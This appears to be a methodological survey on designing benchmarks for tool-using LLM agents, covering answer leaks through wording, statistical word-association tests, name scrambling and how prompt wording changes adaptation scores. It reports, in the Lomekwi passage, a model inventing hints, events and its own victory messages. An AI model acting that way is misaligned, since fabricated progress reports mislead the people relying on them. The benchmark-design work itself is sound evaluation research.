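The best-known weakness of banned-term checks is that they miss paraphrases. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes two combined checks for prompts that might give away their own answers. One measures the overlap in wording between the prompt and the answer, and the other rejects prompts that contain typical answer phrases. Neither detects a prompt that restates the answer in different words.

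Invented brand names can carry a hint through their associations. For one version of the fault-diagnosis environment, Ye named the four monitoring providers Argus, Sentinel, Vantage and Meridian. Argus is a watchman with a hundred eyes in Greek myth, a sentinel is a guard, and a vantage point offers a good view, but a meridian has little to do with watching. Sentinel is also the name of a Microsoft security product. An agent might therefore try Meridian last, even though none of the names is a comparison or a status word.

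This is only a wording preference unless the providers that sound most suitable also work first or for longest. Description length and list order can also reveal which providers work if they correlate with reliability, and a word search checks neither. Length is easy to check separately, and the *AutoLexSteer* filter rejects pairs of clue lists that differ by more than two tokens (words or pieces of words).

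The hardest leaks to anticipate come from words that have no bearing on the answer but happen to appear with it. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) creates such associations deliberately by adding tags such as "[REFERENCE]" to questions used to train agents. The tags contain no information about whether a question requires a tool, so an agent that treats one as a reason to search has learned a shortcut. In the scheduling assistant, the word "quick" might become a similar cue if most requests for a quick meeting happened to arrive while B was working. A designer is unlikely to think of banning "quick", so finding it requires counting how often words appear with each answer.

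### Counting which words go with which group

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should predict the answer in a task that requires understanding language, which gives a simple test for such words. Their claim is debatable for film reviews, where "amazing" does indicate a positive review, but much less so for a test of hidden reliability, where the design requires that the text contain no information about which group works.

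For each word, the designer counts the messages that contain it, n, and finds the fraction of them, p, that arrived while a given group was working. If the word has no connection with the group, p should be close to p₀, the group's share of all messages. The test statistic measures how far apart they are:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Suppose each of the three calendar groups is working when a third of the messages arrive. The word "quick" occurs in 40 messages, 24 of which arrive while B is working. Then p is 0.60 and p₀ is 0.333. The denominator is √(0.333 × 0.667/40), or about 0.075, so z is about 3.6. If "quick" had no connection with B, a z this high would occur about once in 6,000 tries.

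The value of p₀ has to match the schedule. On Ye's 90-turn path ABCA, group A works for 40 turns, so p₀ for A is 0.44. A word with 24 of its 40 uses in those turns has a z of only 2.0.

A designer who tests many words will find some high values by chance. Checking 70 words against each of three groups makes 210 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten will give one even when nothing is wrong. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a word is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.05/210, or about 0.00024, which corresponds to a z of about 3.5.

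By this standard, the z value for "quick" just qualifies, but the word's exact probability is about 0.0005, which is too high. Because z relies on an approximation that works best for large counts, the designer should use the exact binomial probability for words that occur only a few dozen times.

The correction can also hide serious leaks. If a word occurs in seven messages, all while C is working, it predicts C perfectly. The probability of this by chance is (1/3)⁷, or about 0.00046, so the word doesn't qualify either. The correction is appropriate before publishing a claim that a benchmark leaks. When checking a draft, it makes more sense to sort the words by z and look at the highest, because rewriting a harmless message takes little effort.

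Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, the dataset of caption pairs in which workers' writing habits gave away many labels. They tested about 28,000 words with an overall error rate of 1%, so a word needed a z of about 5 to qualify. Even at that threshold, a very large number of words qualified. The words most strongly associated with the neutral label were "for" and "to", which no designer would put on a banned list. This association fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to neutral sentences.

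Models pick up these associations. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time, with no other text. The probability it assigned to a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. With RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference was only about 2 points. The effect may differ in full sentences, since one-word inputs are unnatural.

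A dataset can still be usable if the test finds associated words. *CKBP v2* (2023) applies the test to a collection of plausible and implausible commonsense statements, leaving out words that occur fewer than 20 times. It finds 83 associated words out of 3,852 and concludes that they are too infrequent to matter much. That reasoning is weaker for a test with shifts, because a rare word that appears just after a shift could reveal the answer when the agent most needs it.

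The test also checks only one word at a time. It would flag "window" in the scheduling assistant's messages if most uses came while C was working, but it would miss the word's match with the name `slot_window_lookup`, as well as any pair of words that point to C only in combination.

### Guessing from the text alone

A text-only guessing test also covers combinations. A language model reads the session's descriptions, skill files and user messages in their original order and guesses which group is working, without calling any tools. The designer has to remove the results of calls, and also the agent's calls and replies, because a switch from A to B suggests that A had failed.

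With three equally frequent groups and no leak, the guesser should be right a third of the time, even if one group's description leads it to pick that group every time. With an uneven schedule, the baseline should be the accuracy of the best constant guess. On the 65-turn path ABC, group B works for 25 turns, so always guessing B is right 38% of the time.

The number of texts required depends on the size of the leak. To detect an accuracy of p₁ when chance is p₀, the designer needs about

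n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The two constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a leak of the stated size. With p₀ at 1/3 and p₁ at 0.45, n is about 105 texts, and the guesser would have to be right on at least 44 of them. Detecting a smaller leak takes far more texts, about 318 for an accuracy of 40%. For an obvious leak, such as the word "updated" always marking the working group, three correct guesses on three independent texts are enough, because that would happen by chance only once in 27 tries.

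The texts have to be independent. Asking a model about one text 105 times shows only how consistently it answers. Suppose a designer asks for ten guesses on each of 105 texts, and guesses on the same text have a correlation of 0.8. Each set of ten is then equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent guesses, so all 1,050 guesses provide about as much information as 128 independent ones.

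This is a serious limitation for a benchmark like Ye's, because all sessions in an environment use the same tool descriptions and the user messages share a template. A hundred sessions would therefore be closer to one text than to a hundred. To test the method of writing descriptions, a designer would need about 105 separate sets of tools, with a randomly chosen group working in each. To test only the user messages, the designer could keep the tools and have new messages written for each session.

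A result at chance doesn't prove that the text is neutral. If the guesser is right on 35 of 105 texts, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 43%. The guesser may also miss a cue that a stronger agent would detect, so it should be at least as capable as the agents that will take the test.

An untrained guesser can use only hints whose meaning suggests an answer, so it would miss an association between "quick" and B, however reliable. To find patterns like this, the designer can train a guesser on some of the sessions and test it on the rest, as Brown and colleagues did with questions about videos.

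### Swapping the names

Another test is to swap the names and descriptions of two groups without changing the schedule. The agent is choosing by wording if its calls follow the names to their new groups, and by results if they stay with the group that has worked. Ye's reassignment of roles was a small test of this kind on GPT-5.5.

Swapping group names can reveal the leak through the word "window". If groups B and C exchange names, `slot_window_lookup` belongs to B, but requests containing "window" still arrive while C is the working group. An agent that matches words will call B and fail. The swap can't reveal the leak through "updated", because the harness adds that word to whichever group works, regardless of its name.

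Running agents twice is expensive, so the designer can try the swap on the text-only guesser first. If the guesser picks Sentinel in every arrangement, the name or description is causing that choice, and the designer can replace the name before running any agents.

The choice of swaps also matters. Gardner and colleagues studied datasets in which people had made small edits to existing items, and found that edits best remove associations between words and answers when they change the right answer about half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the associations disappeared. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the answer and the associations stayed much the same, probably because a writer who turns a good review into a bad one also replaces "amazing" with something like "awful".

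If the designer always moved the working group of calendar tools to a new name, the change itself could become a pattern. Full counterbalancing avoids this problem.

### Review by people and models

A careful reader can catch paraphrases and connotations that a program would miss. Ye had a language model draft the dataset and then checked it by hand, but the paper doesn't report the results of that check.

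After their automatic checks, Chen and colleagues took 50 scenarios from each of three subjects and asked three experts to judge every one. The experts found 96% acceptable. Most of the failures were subtle leaks that the word list had missed, such as the phrase "aren't sufficient", which reveals that someone should have done more. If about 4% of all the scenarios had a problem, around 200 of the 5,000 in each subject would still be faulty, though the sample is small and the true number could easily be half or twice that. Nobody checked the experts' judgements against a set of known leaks, so we don't know how many leaks they missed.

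Models can review far more text than people can. *AutoLexSteer* combines a word filter, which removed roughly 18% of 500 candidates, with six yes-or-no questions to GPT-4o, including whether the clues give away the word and whether the two lists match in style. Specific questions are better than a general request to look for bias because a designer can compare each answer with a person's.

The best way to measure either kind of reviewer is to plant leaks. A designer could add a known hint to 20 of 100 descriptions, then count how many of the 20 the reviewer finds and how many clean descriptions it flags. Planted hints can also test agents. The first version of Ye's paper suggested adding verbs that hint at a group to the neutral requests at each shift, to see whether agents follow the hint or the results of their calls.

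As with SNLI, patterns across many texts can escape reviewers who read them one at a time. Chen and colleagues also had experts compare 150 pairs of scenarios, each with one by GPT-4o-mini and one by Claude Sonnet 4. The experts, who were judging quality rather than trying to identify the writer, saw no meaningful difference in 94% of pairs. Yet a simple program found an average of 0.63 numbers per scenario from GPT-4o-mini and 2.11 from Claude. If one model wrote the scheduling requests for the periods when B works and the other wrote the rest, counting numbers could help an agent find B, even after reviewers had approved every request.

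## Replacing meaningful names with arbitrary labels

The checks in the previous section all leave the tools with meaningful names. *Label scrambling* replaces those names with arbitrary ones, such as `tool_k` for `slot_window_lookup`. The word "window" in a request then no longer matches a tool's name, and nobody has to judge whether one name sounds more dependable than another.

Scrambling tool names removes too much information. A test of hidden reliability has to conceal which calendar tools work, but it doesn't need to conceal that they are calendar tools. An agent that does badly with scrambled names may be slow to respond to a shift in reliability, or it may still be looking for a tool that finds meeting slots.

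### What ScrambleToolBench hides

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) simulates a computer system with 28 tools for jobs such as reading files and checking network connections. An agent works through five tasks in one continuous episode, with up to 100 actions per task. The goals are in plain English, such as finding a corrupted log file and submitting its ID. With ordinary tool names, an agent can complete a task with four tool calls and a submission.

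At the start of each episode, a program scrambles four kinds of text.

| Text | Scrambled form | How the agent can work out what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Function names, such as `read_file` | `fn_3d8a` | Call the function and look at the result |
| Parameter names | `arg_0` | Make a call with the wrong inputs and read the error message |
| Names of output fields | `out_c2b` | Look at the values in the fields |
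| Words for success and failure | Two random tokens | Compare the results of several calls |

The commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and ending the episode keep their names, and error messages about inputs stay in plain English.

Even this much scrambling leaves hints about what the tools do. The error messages show the number and type of a tool's inputs, and the tool that checks whether a network port is open is the only one of the 28 that takes an integer. An agent familiar with network software could guess that tool's purpose before using it successfully.

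Scrambling the words for success and failure would be a mistake in the calendar test, because an agent that can't yet tell a success from a failure can't learn which tools work. Even without scrambling, Ye's bare "false" was ambiguous enough to mislead one model.

### What the fall in scores measures

Toh and colleagues ran 15 models for 20 episodes each. On average, models completed all five tasks in 93% of episodes with ordinary names and 32% with scrambled ones. Few models were close to 32%. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed every scrambled episode, while six models completed none. Counting only fully completed episodes also exaggerates the decline, since the average number of tasks solved fell less sharply, from 4.88 to 2.31 out of five.

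The fall reflects the work of discovering what 28 tools do and whether an agent is willing to do it. It doesn't measure how well agents adapt to change, because nothing changes during these episodes. Across all the scrambled conditions, ten of the 15 models ended the episode themselves in at least 84% of their failures, and GPT-5.4 did so in all of its failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every scrambled episode with high reasoning effort but 55% with low effort, quitting the rest before reaching the action limit.

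Toh and colleagues then added what they call mapping drift. Between one task and the next, a quarter of the function names moved to different functions, so the name of a function that read files might now belong to one that looks up a user's groups. The program only rearranged names already on the list, so the list itself didn't show which names had moved.

Average completion fell further, from 0.32 to 0.23. Eight of the models had completed no more than 5% of episodes before the names moved, so their scores could hardly fall. Among the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 0.45 to 0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.60 to 0.35. The two Gemini models that had completed every episode dropped to 0.90, and Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at 1.00.

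For the leading models, the number of actions is more informative than the completion rate. The table gives the average for each task at high reasoning effort.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, fixed names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, moving names | Claude Sonnet 5, fixed names | Claude Sonnet 5, moving names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6 | 40.5 | 50.4 | 45.9 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 30.0 | 25.9 | 33.4 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
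| 4 | 9.0 | 26.8 | 12.7 | 32.9 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 24.3 | 7.0 | 43.2 |

With fixed names, both models were close to the minimum of five actions by the last task, so they had mostly finished discovery. With moving names, Gemini took about 19 more actions on the last task than with fixed names, and Claude took about 36 more. Those differences are the closest thing in the results to a measure of adaptation, and they are large even for a model that completed every episode. They still include some discovery, because the models had successfully used only 21 or 22 of the 28 tools by the end of the first task, and moving names make it harder to keep track of which tools remain untried.

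### A cheap way to find a tool that has moved

Toh and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that agents search exhaustively even though their own records show which name to try next. The argument depends on how the tools move between names. Suppose the file reader moves from name k to name m, the network test from m to p, and the text search from p to k. An agent that needs the file reader calls k and gets the text search. Its records show that the text search used to be at p, so it calls p and gets the network test. The network test used to be at m, so it calls m and gets the file reader.

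Toh and colleagues call this *cycle tracing*. In the benchmark, each change moves seven names round a single ring, so tracing takes at most six extra calls, while trying the other names at random takes about 14 on average. Some tasks need none of the tools that moved. The expected extra cost per task is therefore

(1 − C(21,4)/C(28,4)) × 6 ≈ 4.25

where the fraction is the chance that all four tools needed for a task are among the 21 that stayed put. Over tasks 2 to 5, Gemini actually used 23.7 actions beyond the minimum of five, and Claude used 31.9. After finding that a name had changed, Gemini called the next name in the ring within three actions 11.0% of the time, against 10.8% for choosing at random. Claude did so 14.1% of the time, against 10.6%.

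The models didn't discover that names were passed around a ring, but expecting them to do so is a demanding standard for adaptation. The figure of 4.25 assumes a complete and current record of what every name does, which neither model had. Real software updates don't follow this pattern, and an agent with no reason to expect it might sensibly search more widely. The ring recurred up to four times in an episode, which gave a good learner some chance to notice it. However, a model could also learn the pattern in training, as it could with any pattern in a public generator.

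### Separating the labels from the discovery

Random names might make a task harder even when there is nothing to discover, simply because they are awkward to reason with. Planning problems can test this because their text states exactly what each action requires and changes. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, replaced every name in 360 such problems with a random string and left the rules intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems with ordinary names and 231 with random ones. GPT-5 dropped from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to none.

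The labels themselves therefore lowered performance slightly for the strongest model and severely for weaker ones. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised familiar puzzles, such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid, from their structure. This happened in four of the eight types of problem, though its performance also fell little on the other four.

An older model also did worse as more names were replaced. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B on the same 40 block-stacking problems with increasing shares of the names replaced. The model produced valid plans for 67.5% of the problems with no names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. With only 40 problems, the differences between neighbouring levels mean little, but the overall drop of 11 problems is hard to attribute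 to anything except the vocabulary.

Missing information about inputs can do more damage than missing names. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini functions with anonymous names and real descriptions, but withheld the parameters. Both models scored 0 because they kept calling the functions without inputs. A second model then rewrote the documentation after observing the calls and their results, and after a few rounds GPT-5's accuracy reached 0.86, compared with 0.95 for perfect documentation. When the parameter names were kept but the descriptions were removed, GPT-5 scored 0.75 with documentation that another program had edited without trying the functions.

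Replacing only the names has less predictable effects. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), renaming each function to "func" plus a number caused a slight drop in performance on one dataset and severe failures on two others.

For the calendar tools, these results support a milder form of scrambling. A designer can give the tools arbitrary names but still say, in the same words for every group, that the tool finds free meeting slots and takes a list of participants and a range of dates. The agent then only has to discover which group works. It may rely more on list order, as models did when Wang gave them identical listings, and it may still prefer some tools, since Blankenstein and colleagues found that random text didn't even out models' choices. So the designer still has to rotate the list.

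A shift in the calendar test doesn't reassign any names, so a designer can also compare sessions with and without a shift under both ordinary names and arbitrary labels. ScrambleToolBench doesn't allow this comparison because Toh and colleagues include no condition that reassigns ordinary names. Such a condition would be strange, since `read_file` might then test a network connection.

In an invented example, an agent's target share with ordinary names is 0.86 without a shift and 0.40 with one. With scrambled names, the shares are 0.70 and 0.24. Scrambling lowers the share by 0.16 in both conditions, and the shift lowers it by 0.46 under both sets of names, so the scrambled names made the task harder but had no visible effect on adaptation. If the shift instead lowered the share by 0.60 under scrambled names, either the ordinary names had been helping the agent adapt or the extra load of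 arbitrary names had interfered.

### Nonsense words, random strings and letters

Arbitrary labels can also introduce problems of their own. In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) compared three kinds of label in a text game about a vault with several locked doors. Examining a door yields a random key and a shard. The player can keep examining doors until every key has turned up, or combine the right pair of shards into a machine that supplies whichever key is needed. The number of actions is limited. The program draws new labels for the doors, keys, shards and machine in every episode, so any association a label has is attached to a different object each time.

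Claude Opus 4.8 played the same 40 worlds with each kind of label.

| Kind of label | Example | Episodes solved | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single letters | k | 26 of 40 | None reported |
| Pronounceable nonsense words | mifkand | 24 of 40 | The model invented rules and events |
| Random letters and digits | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 | The model lost track of the objects |

The nonsense words led the model to make up a fantasy game. In one episode, it reported a hint that the game had never given, about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph", then described a "rune-sphere" that could reset the vault. It also wrote its own victory messages. With the random strings, it failed to keep track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that didn't exist.

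The evidence that letters are better than nonsense words comes from the records of play, because the difference in scores, two episodes in 40, could easily be chance. A model following an imaginary plot may still open all the doors by brute force, but its choices reveal little about how it learns.

The drop to a score of 0 with random strings is too large to be chance, but it may not apply elsewhere. Three models completed every ScrambleToolBench episode with labels like `fn_3d8a`, and Gemini 3.1 Pro planned almost as well with random strings as with words. The vault labels mixed capitals, lowercase letters and digits with no common prefix. The agent also had to type them into written commands and had been told to think only briefly. Any of these could explain the score of 0, and the comparison covers just one model.

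Banned-term checks can miss meaningful words. The game is about finding keys, yet one of the published nonsense labels is "varmkey". The filter rejected any word that began or ended with a real word of four letters, but "key" has only three.

The alphabet has enough letters to label the 15 slot-finding tools in Ye's scheduling environment, but a designer should assign them at random for each run. Alphabetical order could give the same hint as numbering the skill files.

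### Scoring one run with every tool as the answer

Drawing new labels for each run evens out an agent's label preferences only on average, over many runs. In a single run, an agent that favors the letter x still benefits if `tool_x` happens to be the right tool. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues remove this luck in their second environment.

The agent has to do a long division. It can work out the answer by hand or call any of 4 to 20 tools, whose names differ only by a letter and whose descriptions are identical. One tool is supposed to return the answer, but every tool actually returns "no result". After the run, the program treats each tool in turn as the correct one and scores the run as if that tool had returned the answer the first time the agent called it.

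Suppose there are four tools, k, a, x and m, and the agent calls k and then a before submitting an answer of its own. It has found the right tool if that tool is k or a, and missed it if it is x or m. Across these four cases, its discovery rate is 2 out of 4. Calling x and m instead would give the same rate, because the rate depends only on how many different tools the agent tries.

This prevents any text from revealing the right tool, because no tool is right while the agent is making its choices. It also prevents a preference for a letter or list position from raising or lowering the score, because every tool takes its turn as the answer in the same run. The effect is the same as full counterbalancing, without the extra runs. Each model's 180 runs yielded 1,560 scored cases, but because these are not all independent observations, Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues rightly calculate their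 margins of error from whole runs.

The method works only because the run would have been the same, whichever tool was right, until the agent called that tool. It can't show what an agent does after a success, so it couldn't replace a full session with the calendar tools, but it would suit the search that follows a shift. When the shift happens, a designer could save the session, make every slot-finding call fail for one request, and record the order in which the agent tries the groups. Scoring that record once with B as the new working group and once with C would cancel out any preference the agent has between them.

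Replacing names with arbitrary labels doesn't stop a model from reaching the answer another way. Qwen3.5-27B found the right tool in only 2% of scored cases because it solved 157 of 180 divisions by hand. A different prompt made it try far more tools. Ye's support tools similarly let models bypass the search.

### Names that a model learned in training

An agent that has practised on a benchmark's own tasks may respond to familiar tool names out of habit, and renaming the tools can expose this. *EO-Gym* (2026), an environment for agents that analyse satellite images, includes a light version of this test, which changes only the first word of each name, so `compute_vegetation_mask` becomes `derive_vegetation_mask`.

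The widest test of this kind, in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 16 environments and studies models fine-tuned on records of successful runs. The test replaces action names with synonyms in one version and with meaningless symbols in another. Both versions keep a full description of every action, so an agent can look up the new names.

In a text simulation of science experiments, fine-tuning raised Gemma3-12B's score from 38.7 to 84.7, a gain of 46 points. When either synonyms or symbols replaced the original names, the trained model beat the untrained one by only about 21 points, so more than half of the apparent improvement had depended on the original names. In a simulated online shop, by contrast, training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 9.6 to 88.9, and the trained model still scored above 81 with either set of new names.

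Gu and colleagues suggest that models memorise names when they have many actions to learn from limited examples. That fits these two cases, but Gu and colleagues didn't vary the number of actions independently. Renaming can also hurt a model without this training. GPT-5-mini's score in another version of the shop was 36.2 with the original names, 34.2 with synonyms and 1.3 with symbols. It is therefore best to compare a trained model's fall after renaming with the same model's fall before training.

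Some trained agents kept using the old action names after the environment had corrected the agents. In one run, the action "click" had become "press". The agent tried to click, received a message to use "press" instead, and tried to click again. This looks like a perseverative error in the card-sorting test, but the habit came from training, not from earlier success in the session. A benchmark of adaptation that used familiar action names could fail to distinguish habits learned in training from those formed during the session.

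To measure the habit directly, Gu and colleagues made both names available at once, with identical effects, and counted how often an agent used each. They ran every test twice, with the old names listed first and then the new ones, and averaged the counts. Their measure of interface reliance is

IR = exp[(1/K) Σ log((n_old + 1)/(n_new + 1))]

Here K is the number of tasks, n_old and n_new are the number of times the agent uses the old and new names in one task, and the sum runs over all tasks. If an agent uses the old name nine times and the new one once, the ratio for that task is 10/2, or 5. If it uses each name once in a second task, the ratio there is 1, and the IR over both is √5, or about 2.2. An agent with no preference has an IR of 1.

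Models not trained on records of agent tasks mostly had an IR near or below 1. One of the AgentLM models, which had such training, reached 15.5 in a simulated household. Yet the same model had an IR of 1.00 in the online shop, where renaming had cut its score from 61.2 to below 5. This may be partly because an agent that calls neither name also gets an IR of 1. An agent may also have no preference when both names are available but still fail when the familiar one is removed. Designers should therefore run the renamed version as well as measure the preference.

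Such habits can also come from sources other than training on a particular benchmark. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on requests without any list of tools. When asked ten times, a model gave its most common tool name in 61% to 78% of its answers on average, so models favor certain names even before they see a tool list. When a tool that did the same job had a different name, four recent strong models chose a wrong or non-existent tool in 19.6% to 31.4% of cases, up from 3.9% to 8.6% with the standard names.

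Methods meant to reduce such errors made the problem worse. One lowered the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 22.7% to 13.2% with standard names, but raised it from 50.4% to 58.9% with the new ones. Replacing a familiar name with a synonym can therefore change a model's error rate, even when a reader would see no difference in meaning. If only the calendar tools in group A had familiar names, an agent could make more mistakes with those in groups B and C for reasons unrelated to the shift.

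## How wording changes the adaptation that is measured

Arbitrary labels remove hints from tool names, but an agent also reads instructions, skill files and failure messages. This text can change the score even if it gives no clue about which tools work. For example, if every skill file describes calendar groups A, B and C as competing services, the agent can't tell from the descriptions which group works, but it may still conclude that one group is enough.

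Ye tested three changes of this kind. One changed how the text related the tool groups to each other, one gave the agent a strategy, and one made failure messages clearer.

### Rivals or parts of a whole

*Set framing* is wording that presents tool groups as rivals or as complementary parts, without indicating which groups work. Ye wrote both versions for two environments, fault diagnosis (four tool groups) and cloud storage (five), and adapted the descriptions, skill files and tool results to each. In the complementary version of fault diagnosis, the groups are feeds that cover different parts of a service, and each skill file includes the sentence "To see the whole picture, you need all of them." In the rival version, the groups are competing monitoring providers, and the skill files include "All of them could complete the same given task."

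Each of the four models ran eight sessions with each version in each environment, with 15 turns per period. This gave 64 matched pairs of sessions. In 53 of the pairs, the agent called fewer groups per turn under the rival wording, which would happen by chance about once in ten million tries.

| Model | Environment | Groups called per turn, complementary | Groups called per turn, rival | Φ, complementary | Φ, rival |
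|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Fault diagnosis | 3.49 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| | Cloud storage | 4.32 | 2.90 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Fault diagnosis | 3.81 | 2.80 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| | Cloud storage | 4.33 | 2.71 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | Fault diagnosis | 4.00 | 2.06 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| | Cloud storage | 5.00 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Fault diagnosis | 2.82 | 2.57 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
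| | Cloud storage | 3.47 | 1.23 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Calling fewer groups raised Φ, the product of the target shares after each shift, only when the agent settled on the group that worked. In cloud storage, the rival wording led both GPT-5.5 and Gemini to call fewer groups, little more than one per turn. GPT-5.5's Φ rose to 0.28, but Gemini's reached only 0.04 because Gemini mostly settled on a group that didn't work.

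The very low scores under the complementary wording are weak evidence of poor adaptation. GPT-5.5 followed the skill files' instructions to call every group on every turn. If each of the four fault-diagnosis groups works for one period, an agent that calls all four equally has a Φ of (1/4)³, or about 0.02, even if it has identified the working group. Continuing to try a broken feed is also reasonable, because the wording implies that no other feed can replace it.

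These two environments had no neutral version, so the results can't show how much either wording changed the agents' behavior. They do suggest a problem with the neutral text of the scheduling environment, which never states whether one calendar group is enough. In a real office, three calendar services might hold different appointments, and a careful assistant would check them all. Some of GPT-5.5's extra calls there may come from a reasonable guess that the job requires checking all three.

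### Giving the agent a strategy

In the scheduling environment, Ye added a short policy to the harness's default instructions, telling the agent to keep using the tool that had succeeded most recently and to switch to another tool group as soon as that tool failed. The policy also included the sentence "Avoid mixing tools from different tool groups in the same turn."

The policy favours no group, so it gives no clue about which one works. The table compares 16 trees per model without the policy and eight with it. Φ is the average over all nine endpoints, and the last two columns cover periods when group C worked.

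| Model | Φ, default | Φ, with policy | Turns with no call to C, default | Turns with no call to C, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |

The policy changed the ranking as well as the scores. GPT-5.5 and MiMo had almost the same average Φ under the default instructions, but GPT-5.5 scored more than five times as high as MiMo with the policy and overtook both DeepSeek and Gemini. A developer choosing a model by Φ would therefore pick DeepSeek based on the default runs but GPT-5.5 based on the runs with the policy.

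GPT-5.5's average of 0.86 over the nine endpoints is close to the best it could have achieved. Each session has one to three real shifts, depending on the endpoint, and an agent that always stays with a group after a success and switches after a failure would average about 0.87. GPT-5.5 could therefore track which group worked, and its default score of 0.14 mostly reflects how it chose to use the tools.

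DeepSeek improved partly because fewer of its runs got stuck. After the last shift on the path ABAC, 9 of its 16 default runs made at most a fifth of their calls to C, compared with none of the runs with the policy.

These gains don't show that either model could have worked out the strategy unaided, because the policy supplied it. The policy warned that tools can stop working, told the agent to switch groups instead of trying every tool in a broken group, and discouraged calls to more than one group. Discouraging extra calls probably helped GPT-5.5 most, since it had lost most of its score through them and had left C out on only 18% of turns when C was working. Testing each part of the policy in separate runs could check this.

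Ye notes that the two models that responded, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, also score higher on a general index of model ability (56 and 44) than MiMo (37) and Gemini (36). With only four models, two of them one point apart, the link between ability and responding is a hypothesis to test on more models.

Another possible explanation for MiMo's result is that the model didn't recognise when a tool had failed. It had taken a bare "false" from a broken tool to mean that nobody was free, and an agent can't follow an instruction to switch after a failure it doesn't recognise. Testing the policy with clear failure messages would distinguish this problem from an inability to follow the rule, but Ye didn't run that test.

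### Saying that a tool is unavailable

Ye tested clearer failure messages alone, with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek on the path ABCA. The new message said that the tool was temporarily unavailable but named no alternative. GPT-5.5's Φ was 0.06 over 16 runs with the bare message and 0.05 over five with the clearer one. DeepSeek had four runs with each message, and its averages were 0.34 and 0.36.

With a clearer message, GPT-5.5 called all three groups on 17% of turns after the last shift, down from 32%, but its score didn't improve. The message seems to have narrowed its search without making it commit to the working group.

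DeepSeek's result is much less informative. Under each message, two of its four runs had a Φ near 0, so the other two must have averaged about 0.7. With runs that far apart, each average could easily be off by 0.4, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

The word "temporarily" may also have made a benefit harder to detect. It makes the failure clearer, but it also implies that the tool will soon recover, which is a reason to try it again on the next turn. A message that the service had closed might have produced a different result. These runs therefore rule out a large benefit for GPT-5.5 from this message, but they don't establish whether failure messages matter.

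### Knowing that a search can succeed

The long-division experiment by Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that neutral text can change a score. The agent could do the division itself or try tools with arbitrary names and identical descriptions.

In the baseline version, the prompt mentioned only that the tools existed and that the agent could call them. Each tool's description added that calling it "may or may not help", and the instructions were to act efficiently under a strict token budget. A second version added that exactly one tool could solve the problem. The table shows the percentage of scored cases in which each model found that tool. Each model had 180 runs with the baseline prompt.

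| Model | Baseline prompt | Told that one tool works |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 29% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 10% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2% | 60% |
| Qwen3 32B | 6% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15% | 89% |

In the baseline results, larger Qwen3.5 models appeared worse at discovering tools, but with the extra sentence, the largest of the four became the best. Its average number of tool calls rose from 0.2 to 5.6 per run, in tasks that offered 8.7 tools on average.

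Models scored low at baseline for different reasons. Qwen3.5 27B had little reason to search, since it could do most of the divisions by hand. Qwen3 32B solved none by hand, so trying the tools was its only realistic chance of success, but it rarely tried them. The second version shows that it was able to search, but it didn't start searching without being told there was something to find.

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models are overconfident, while the largest use cheap tool calls to guard against their own arithmetic errors. In the second version, Qwen3.5 27B still solved 119 problems by hand while making all those calls, and the 9B model made no tool calls in 80 of its 180 runs. These results fit the explanation, but the evidence comes from call counts and samples of the models' reasoning. The researchers propose asking a model to estimate its chance of solving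 the problem without tools before it decides whether to use them.

The scheduling environment's instructions have the same gap. The agent isn't told that some calendar group always works, so after groups A and B fail, it might reasonably conclude that the calendar system is down. A designer could tell the agent that exactly one group works at any given time, without revealing which one or how to find it. Unlike Ye's policy, this would let the agent choose its own strategy.

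### One puzzle, several stories

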